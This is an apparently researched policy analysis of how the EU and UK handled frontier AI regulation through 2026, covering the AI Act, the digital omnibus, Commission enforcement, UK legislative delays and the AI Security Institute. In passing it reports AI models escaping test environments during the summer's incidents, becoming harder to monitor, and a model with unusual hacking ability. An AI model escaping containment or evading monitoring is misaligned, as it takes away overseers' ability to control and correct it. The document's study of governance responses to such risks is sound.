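Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to propose it. The European Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal until they agree on one text. They usually do the final bargaining in closed meetings called trilogues.

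### How frontier models entered the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The draft banned a few practices, put heavy duties on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, and left most other uses alone. A model with no particular use did not fit this scheme. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that the Council and Parliament made later.

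The idea of regulating general-purpose AI is older than ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked for such rules in 2021. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the Council, proposed some duties for general-purpose AI. The Council adopted a mild version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, and left the details to the Commission.

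ChatGPT made Parliament more ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A dozen MEPs working on the Act replied in April that they were determined to set rules for very powerful AI. Other experts wanted the Act to cover these models because of bias, or because small firms that built products on a model would otherwise carry legal burdens that its developer escaped. In June Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to make developers of "foundation models" assess and reduce risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Many who voted for this were probably not thinking of human extinction, but the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised it in September, when she quoted to Parliament a statement that called reducing the risk a global priority.

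Kingdon's theory fits this history well. When ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, a bill was already moving through the EU institutions, and specialists had a proposal ready to add to it.

### The attempt at self-regulation

In November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the makers of foundation models, without penalties at first, and argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI. Earlier that month, Parliament's officials had walked out of a meeting after large member states asked to drop the rules for these models.

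France and Germany had AI companies to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, was raising money as Europe's answer to OpenAI, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had just announced a funding round of about $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, held shares in it and campaigned against the rules. Until then, nearly every developer the rules would burden had been American, so European politicians risked few jobs or votes at home by supporting the rules. The French government now opposed the kind of duties it had proposed 18 months earlier.

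That reversal suggests that local interests matter, as they did in Gary, the Indiana steel town that was slow to regulate its main employer. Italy fits this explanation less well, since it had no developer of similar standing. All three governments also gave a reason they could defend openly, which was that Europe should not regulate a technology before learning to produce it. Sincere disagreement and concern for national companies would have led to the same position, so how much each one mattered cannot be determined from the paper alone.

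The three governments won part of what they wanted. Under the December deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold California later chose, but probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded it at the time, so Mistral avoided the heavier duties for a while. Developers would also help write a code of practice explaining how to comply, and they could be fined for not complying.

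| Stage | European Union |
|---|---|
| First official statement of the risk | September 2023 at the latest (von der Leyen) |
| First bill text | April 2021 for the AI Act; May 2023 for Parliament's rules on foundation models |
| First recorded floor vote | 14 June 2023 |
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024; duties on models from 2 August 2025; power to enforce them from 2 August 2026 |

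Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Such a wide margin would be expected if members dislike close recorded votes on the subject, but it could also reflect the years Parliament had to reach a compromise.

### What companies spent

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their lobbying budgets in its transparency register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up the digital industry's declarations and found that the total rose 34%, from about €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures are self-reported and cover lobbying on every subject, including privacy and competition.

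Meetings are a more direct measure of access. By the autumn of 2023, senior Commission officials had recorded 97 meetings on AI that year. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 of them (87%) with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with researchers. Companies have more staff to request meetings, so the imbalance need not reflect the officials' preferences. The imbalance also did not keep frontier models out of the law. The most effective pressure seems to have come through national governments, and the EU's register does not cover companies' conversations with ministers in Paris or Berlin.

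### Changes after the vote

Once a law exists, politicians who want to avoid its subject can no longer keep it off the agenda, but they can still delay the law or let related measures lapse. Several parts of the EU's plan for AI fell behind schedule after 2024.

| Measure | Original plan | Outcome | Recorded vote on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability directive | Proposed September 2022 | Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025 | None |
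| Code of practice for models | Ready by 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | None |
| Duties on model developers | 2 August 2025 | On time | Not applicable |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time | Not applicable |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 423 to 57 |
| Rules for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | Same vote |

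The liability directive would have made it easier for victims to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission dropped it in an annex to its annual work programme, saying that it foresaw no agreement. This is as close to a non-decision as anything in the EU record, because the proposal ended without any legislator voting against it. On the same day in Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation, but the Commission denied yielding to American pressure. The Commission may have withdrawn the directive because it had no chance of passing, since national governments had shown little enthusiasm for it and a revised law on defective products already covered software.

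Independent experts drafted the code of practice, with about a thousand participants. Rights holders thought its copyright rules too weak, and developers objected to compulsory outside evaluation. In March 2025 several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that a new draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, while assessment of loss of control stayed compulsory. The draft therefore treated catastrophic risk more strictly than harms that more voters have experienced, which is the opposite of what strategic avoidance would predict. Dataconomy reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code and Meta refused.

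The law itself also delayed enforcement. Developers had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not compel information from them or fine them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. The Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, ten months into the 12-month gap (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

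The gap mattered that spring, when officials wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with MEPs, reportedly because of short notice. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. In late May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were about to visit San Francisco to ask for access.

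### The digital omnibus

The largest change was the digital omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Four months earlier, after dozens of European companies had asked for a pause, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." MLex reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also opposed delay but insisted that technical standards had to be ready.

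European Parliament Research records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national regulators as reasons for the delay. Both problems were real, but the governments that benefited from the extra time were partly responsible for them, since appointing regulators was their job.

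Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq. Parliament approved the resulting deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it moved.

About 27% of MEPs voting on the omnibus abstained, compared with 8% on the AI Act. An abstention can protect an MEP from both the companies that wanted a delay and the groups that opposed it. But the omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so an MEP who liked the ban and disliked the delay had good reason to abstain. The package fits the theory of credit claiming quite well, because legislators put a ban that protects identifiable victims into force within months and postponed duties whose benefits few people would notice.

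However, the postponed duties concern matters such as hiring, credit and machinery, not catastrophic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. In some respects the omnibus strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for these models, by giving it sole authority over more of the systems that developers build on their own models. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act, but this may change little because the codes are voluntary.

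Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes were cosmetic and gave Brussels more time. She believes the Act overregulates, so she wanted a deeper revision. A delay suits politicians who do not want to choose between critics like her and the Act's defenders.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, order its withdrawal and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law.

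The Commission presented these powers cautiously. Its guidance answered a question about what would change on 2 August by calling talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and saying that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Regulators often prefer cooperation because it gets them information faster than a court case. Cooperation would also suit an official who did not want a fight with an American company.

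| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials say that they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents |
| 10 August | Procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines take effect |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss of control |
| October | Specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
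| November | Further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are in preparation |

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models and a change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in Europe, so he has seen that approach from the companies' side.

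OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

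No formal proceedings had begun by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that proceedings could start that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Four months is a short time for a regulator to prepare its first case, particularly one that a company might challenge in court.

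The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. One of the AI Office's questions is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, which suggests that the office does not accept the lawyers' reading. If the lawyers are right, the strictest frontier law in force would not cover the best-known loss-of-control incidents so far. Lawmakers exempted research before any model had broken out of a test, so they are unlikely to have done it to avoid the issue.

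Staffing may show the Commission's priorities better than its statements do. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, citing Virkkunen's answer to a question about advanced models. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the gap is wide. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council called on the Commission to give the office adequate resources but left the amount to later budget negotiations, which let them ask for strong enforcement without yet paying for it.

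Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that called for the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and the removal of models from the market. The letter also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Two of the 720 MEPs signed it, although many others may never have received it.

### Why blame works differently in Brussels

Arnold's conditions for traceability are hard to meet in the EU, even when a law is famous. A French voter who dislikes the AI Act would have to divide the blame among a Commission she did not elect, 81 French MEPs from competing parties and a minister who cast one of 27 votes in the Council. The decisive bargaining happened in trilogues, which left no public record. By comparison, an American voter who dislikes a federal law can find out how her senator voted and vote against him.

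European elections do little to help voters hold EU officials accountable, because voters often use them to judge their national government and the result does not directly replace the Commission. In *Blaming Europe?* (2014), the political scientists Sara Hobolt and James Tilley found that citizens who hold the EU responsible for a bad outcome lack a good way to punish those in charge and tend to lose trust in the EU as a whole. National ministers can also easily shift blame by voting for a rule in Brussels and then complaining about it at home.

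This means the legislator in the simple model has less to gain from backing an AI law, has less to fear from its opponents, and would be blamed less for ignoring a warning. Her own convictions and her reputation among colleagues therefore count for more. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, did not stand again in 2024.

Enforcement changes this because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so after a disaster journalists and MEPs would know at once which institution to question. Hood's idea of abstinence explains why many governments would prefer not to hold that job. In September, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". His remark placed responsibility on the companies, where most of it belongs, but it also showed how quickly the Commission had to answer for them.

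### Insulation as a help and as a weakness

Distance from voters may have made early legislation possible. Officials and MEPs could spend three years on a technical law without fearing attack advertisements, and could plan for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. But members of the Council and Parliament also had ordinary reasons to act. They could claim credit for the world's first comprehensive AI law, and its heaviest costs fell on foreign companies. Resistance became serious only when European developers had something to lose, and voters were no closer to the decision then, in November 2023, than they had been in June.

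On the other reading, insulation from voters made it easy to soften the law later. Few voters would notice a withdrawn directive or a deadline that moved by 16 months. The Commission could publicly rule out a pause and propose a delay four months later with little electoral risk. But voters can miss changes to laws anywhere. New York's legislators face voters directly, yet they weakened the RAISE Act after passing it.

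The frontier rules are the best evidence against the view that the EU's delays were a way to avoid dealing with catastrophic risk. They were new, and the most powerful companies and the US government disliked them, so a Commission that wanted to reduce conflict should have postponed them first. Yet its November 2025 proposal kept their dates, months before anyone had heard of Mythos or the summer's escapes. The Commission probably did this less out of courage than because those rules didn't depend on national regulators or finished standards.

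The Commission could still soften the rules through weak enforcement, which would be harder to see than a changed date. It could keep asking questions, accept promises and never open a case. Voters would have little to do with such a choice, because the main risk of issuing a fine might be retaliation from Washington. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If the Commission opened no proceedings over the summer's incidents, its motive would be hard to judge, because the research exemption is a respectable legal reason to stop. That exemption would not raise the same doubt about a request for access to a model already on the European market, but by early December the Commission had not announced such a request.

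## Case history: the United Kingdom

In December 2026 Britain had no frontier AI law in force, although it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments of both main parties had acknowledged the dangers of frontier AI. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised a law and had a large enough majority in the House of Commons to pass one without other parties' votes.

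| Stage | United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| First official statement of the risk | October 2023 at the latest (Rishi Sunak) |
| First bill text | None from the government |
| First recorded vote | None on a government bill, since there was none |
| Enactment | None |
| Entry into force | None |

Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who organised the summit, said in a speech shortly before it that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. That November, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI authority, but it dealt with AI in general. Peers were still debating a similar bill on 4 June 2026. In that debate, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

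### Two years of postponement

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the roughly 40 bills it listed was on AI. Ministers still had a short bill in mind that would have required developers to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) their largest models for testing, which they had agreed to do voluntarily at Bletchley.

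| Date | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The bill expected by Christmas did not appear | Proposals unfinished |
| February 2025 | Ministers put it off until at least the summer | A wish to align with Washington, and fear of deterring AI companies |
| June 2025 | Ministers planned one wide bill, including copyright, for a later session | The dispute over copyright |
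| First half of 2026 | Plans to require testing before release lapsed | None announced |
| July 2026 | The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department drafting the plans | Reorganisation of government |
| December 2026 | The business secretary rejected a domestic law | Fear of losing access to frontier models |

Some of Britain's early caution about AI rules came from California. In a Lords debate in November 2024, less than eight weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a member of a committee that had called for mandatory safety tests said the bill had worried companies of every size. The speaker, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), wanted safety rules for the riskiest models but asked ministers to make innovation and competition "their guiding focus". So someone who wanted tests could sincerely argue for taking time to introduce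 them.

The February 2025 delay is the easiest to connect with the American alliance. Just after President Trump took office, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. Days later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Labour sources then told the Guardian that ministers had rethought the bill after Trump's election. Ministers also wanted investment, and American technology companies announced about £31 billion of it when Trump visited Britain that September. Pleasing the US government and attracting American investment both called for restraint on regulation, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

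Ministers had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, and musicians, authors and many peers objected. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, decided to cover copyright and safety in one bill. In Wilson's terms, this attached a measure with a few companies on one side to a fight between two organised industries, which made the safety measure harder to pass. A minister who wanted to bury the testing duty could have done the same, but governments often combine related measures to save parliamentary time. Critics also doubted that the safety part would achieve much. A witness told a parliamentary committee that officials had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

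Political turmoil is a better explanation for 2026 than for the earlier years. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over much of the work. Kanishka Narayan, Starmer's AI minister, kept the job and began to attend cabinet, so the new government did not have to learn the subject from scratch.

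Ministers may also have wanted to avoid blame for breaking a promise. Until 2026, each postponement of the testing bill came with a new plan, so nobody had to announce that the bill had been abandoned, and Parliament never voted on dropping it. This motive differs from wanting to keep voters from hearing about catastrophic risk, and it would apply equally to a promise on any other subject.

### The pressure of autumn 2026

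Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Sobel had already planned the bill. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he cited OpenAI's July incident and said he would table a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. He conceded that the bill might not lead to an international agreement by itself, but thought it would force the government to face the threat.

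Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the members of the two Houses, wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Sobel, over 125 parliamentarians backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so a ban seems to have been harder to support, though the letter's organisers may also have had less time to collect names. The former ministers' support fits the prediction that people speak more freely when they have less to lose. They may also have signed because they had more confidence in their own judgement, or because campaigners sought out well-known names.

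The government said the bill was not the right approach. Its objection could easily be sincere, because a British ban would not bind the American and Chinese companies most likely to build such a system. Narayan's argument at the Labour conference that month was weaker. He said that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

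John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law, because training on unlicensed work can lead to a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore train a model abroad and sell it to British customers. Narayan was using copyright to argue that Britain did not need a safety law, a year after it had been a reason to delay one.

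OpenAI also called for legislation that autumn. It had already endorsed an audit law in Illinois and faced enforceable duties in the European Union, so a similar British law would have added little to its obligations. Even so, its support makes it harder to argue that any British law would drive developers away.

Parliamentary committees also pressed ministers. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asked for immediate action, mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee opened its inquiry into AI safety on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left. It put their evidence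 to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then questioned AISI and government officials.

### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), four weeks after that hearing and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to the governing party. The report listed ten gaps in British law and practice. Rules in other jurisdictions already address most of them, at least in part.

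| Gap | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | New York defines critical harm by deaths, injuries and damage |
| Legal power to get access to models | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | The EU's AI Office is asking about containment, but its power over tests is disputed |
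| Safety evidence before release | The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The EU and California require it |
| Power to restrict or stop a model | The Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU's heavier duties also cover the most capable models that anyone can download |
| Liability and redress | The EU's law on defective products covers software |
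| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks |

The committee thought one frontier AI bill would not be enough and suggested combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. This breadth may make its advice more useful in the long run, but it also gives ministers a reason to delay, as the breadth of Kyle's bill did in 2025. A government wanting to move quickly could begin with incident reporting and access to models, which would also produce evidence for later decisions.

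Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, in this case until about 18 January 2027. Burnham gave Byrne part of an answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of committee chairs. The prime minister set out four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026): human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. Byrne replied that these echoed many of the committee's own. But the committee had asked for domestic law, while Burnham wanted an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

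AISI had just sent Burnham a letter, which he had asked it to publish. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes AISI's leaders as writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way, which weakens the case for waiting for better information.

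The Prime Minister announced an AI cabinet committee, which he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services, but no frontier AI bill. Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that international cooperation would come before dedicated legislation.

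Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to MPs, which gave him the kind of public warning that, in the simple model, makes doing nothing riskier for a politician. A prime minister who wanted to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda would not have publicised the letter. His conduct is better described as raising the subject while passing the decision to a forum where Britain is one country among many. This fits Weaver's description of passing the buck, but an international agreement is also the obvious remedy for a technology that other countries build.

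### Whether a law would cost Britain access

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's frankest explanation when he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might lose access to the frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

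The fear is reasonable for AISI. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The European Commission, which had a law but could not yet enforce it, was still preparing to ask for access in late May. These two cases cannot show that the absence of a law explains the difference in access, because AISI also had three years of testing experience that Anthropic could use.

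The danger looks smaller for ordinary customers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected four releases in 100, but privacy and competition law probably account for some of the difference. A company might be more willing to leave Britain because it is a much smaller market than the EU, but it would have to give up British revenue to avoid tests it already undergoes voluntarily.

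Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that rules with nobody to regulate were as bad as no rules. Three American states had passed frontier AI laws by then, although none required independent tests before release. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Byrne answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for medicines and cars made elsewhere. Reynolds' argument is, at least in form, a sincere disagreement about the remedy, since he made it openly on television and it matches what officials reportedly feared.

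### The AI Security Institute in place of a law

While no law existed, AISI allowed ministers in both governments to say that experts were testing the most dangerous models, and developers avoided compulsory duties. In the simple model, even a study could delay a law, and AISI is a much more convincing substitute for legislation.

The institute is also useful in its own right. In a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) says that it has more than 100 technical specialists and that the government cannot rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. Cavanaugh and Singer credit the institute with convening the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, and say that over 12,500 people work in the British AI assurance industry that has grown around it. The institute gives Britain leverage that a new regulator might take years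 to earn, and when the summer's incidents happened, Britain had people who could investigate them.

AISI has also produced unwelcome findings. It published an account of its own failures in July and told the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control. Successive governments kept funding it, which suggests they wanted to know about the danger even when they did not want to legislate.

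AISI's weakness is that it depends on the companies it examines. In 2024, after reports that developers were not giving the institute the access they had promised, a Commons committee asked the government to name the models AISI had been unable to test, according to Computer Weekly. The business committee made a similar point in 2026, noting that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

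Reynolds used this dependence as an argument against legislation, since a law might offend the companies and end their cooperation. That argument gets stronger as the institute's access becomes more valuable. AISI could therefore make a law less likely, even if nobody set it up for that purpose, unless Parliament writes the access into law before the companies have a reason to withdraw it.

### A clause in the cyber security bill

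The government did seek some power over developers in 2026, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the bill, and by early September peers were also calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which aimed to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and left the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

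Smith, who opposed the clause, wrote that ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The clause could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. She complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

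That is hard to reconcile with Reynolds' warning. If a legal power to order tests would drive developers away, the October clause should have worried him too. Ministers may have seen a difference between a power they can hold in reserve and a duty that applies to every release. The clause also let them gain authority over AI without promoting a frontier AI bill, so the companies, the American government and the public had less to react to. Twight expected legislators to hide their help for an industry, but here ministers seem to have been quiet about a measure the industry might dislike.

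On 30 November Burnham was still promising to pass the bill. Less than two weeks earlier, the business committee had listed the lack of legal access to models as a gap, so the clause had not yet settled the question of access.

### What a parliamentary system changes

A British government with a majority faces far fewer obstacles to passing a bill than the bill's supporters would in Congress. It controls most of the Commons timetable and can usually pass what it wants. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot normally veto them. Such obstacles therefore cannot explain why the cabinet as a whole did not legislate, although opposition from colleagues may explain why an individual minister stayed silent.

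Ordinary MPs can raise a subject with almost no political risk, but they can rarely turn it into law. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025). MPs cannot call votes on the topic there, so nobody had to take a position that voters could later check. In reply, the minister talked first about data centres and new medicines, then about safety, and then about making Britain one of the best places to start a business (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

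Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. His bill's second reading was set for Friday 13 November. The Commons debates few such bills, because other bills take priority on the handful of Fridays reserved for backbenchers' bills. When time runs out, a single MP can stop a bill from going forward by calling out "object", as government whips often do, and no list shows who opposed it. This is a good example of what Bachrach and Baratz called a non-decision, though the procedure stops bills on every subject.

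As a committee chair, Byrne cannot hold up a government bill the way Senator Ted Cruz could hold up a bill in his committee. But the whole House of Commons elected Byrne, so he can criticise ministers of his own party without their permission. Britain is therefore likely to have many hearings and warnings even when it has no law, and counting debates will overstate how close Parliament is to acting.

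Money is also a smaller threat in Britain. The law caps what candidates can spend and allows outside groups only small sums to campaign for or against any one of them, so no network could spend against Sobel on the scale that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. MPs have more to fear from party whips, who influence promotion, but whips seldom object when an MP signs a letter or speaks in Westminster Hall. They would object to a vote against the government, but that vote can't happen without a bill.

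Voters can trace inaction more easily to a British government than to Congress, because a single party could have acted and did not. The prospect of blame should therefore push ministers towards a law, most strongly early in a parliament. With the model's illustrative values and a 10% yearly chance of a visible disaster, a government elected in July 2024 faced a 41% chance of one during its five-year term, above the 31% threshold that justifies a law. By December 2026, with an election due by August 2029, the chance of a disaster before the election was about 25%. A yearly chance of 14% would put it back above the threshold, and AISI's letter was a reason to raise the yearly estimate.

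Ministers' discussions with one another remain private. In September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation, and Narayan replied that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, although he had published an article in the Times. Ministers are expected to defend cabinet decisions in public even if they argued against them, so an AI minister would have given much the same answers whether or not they wanted a bill. The National Archives normally receives government papers after 20 years, so historians should be able to read the cabinet's discussions of the 2024 bill in the mid-2040s.
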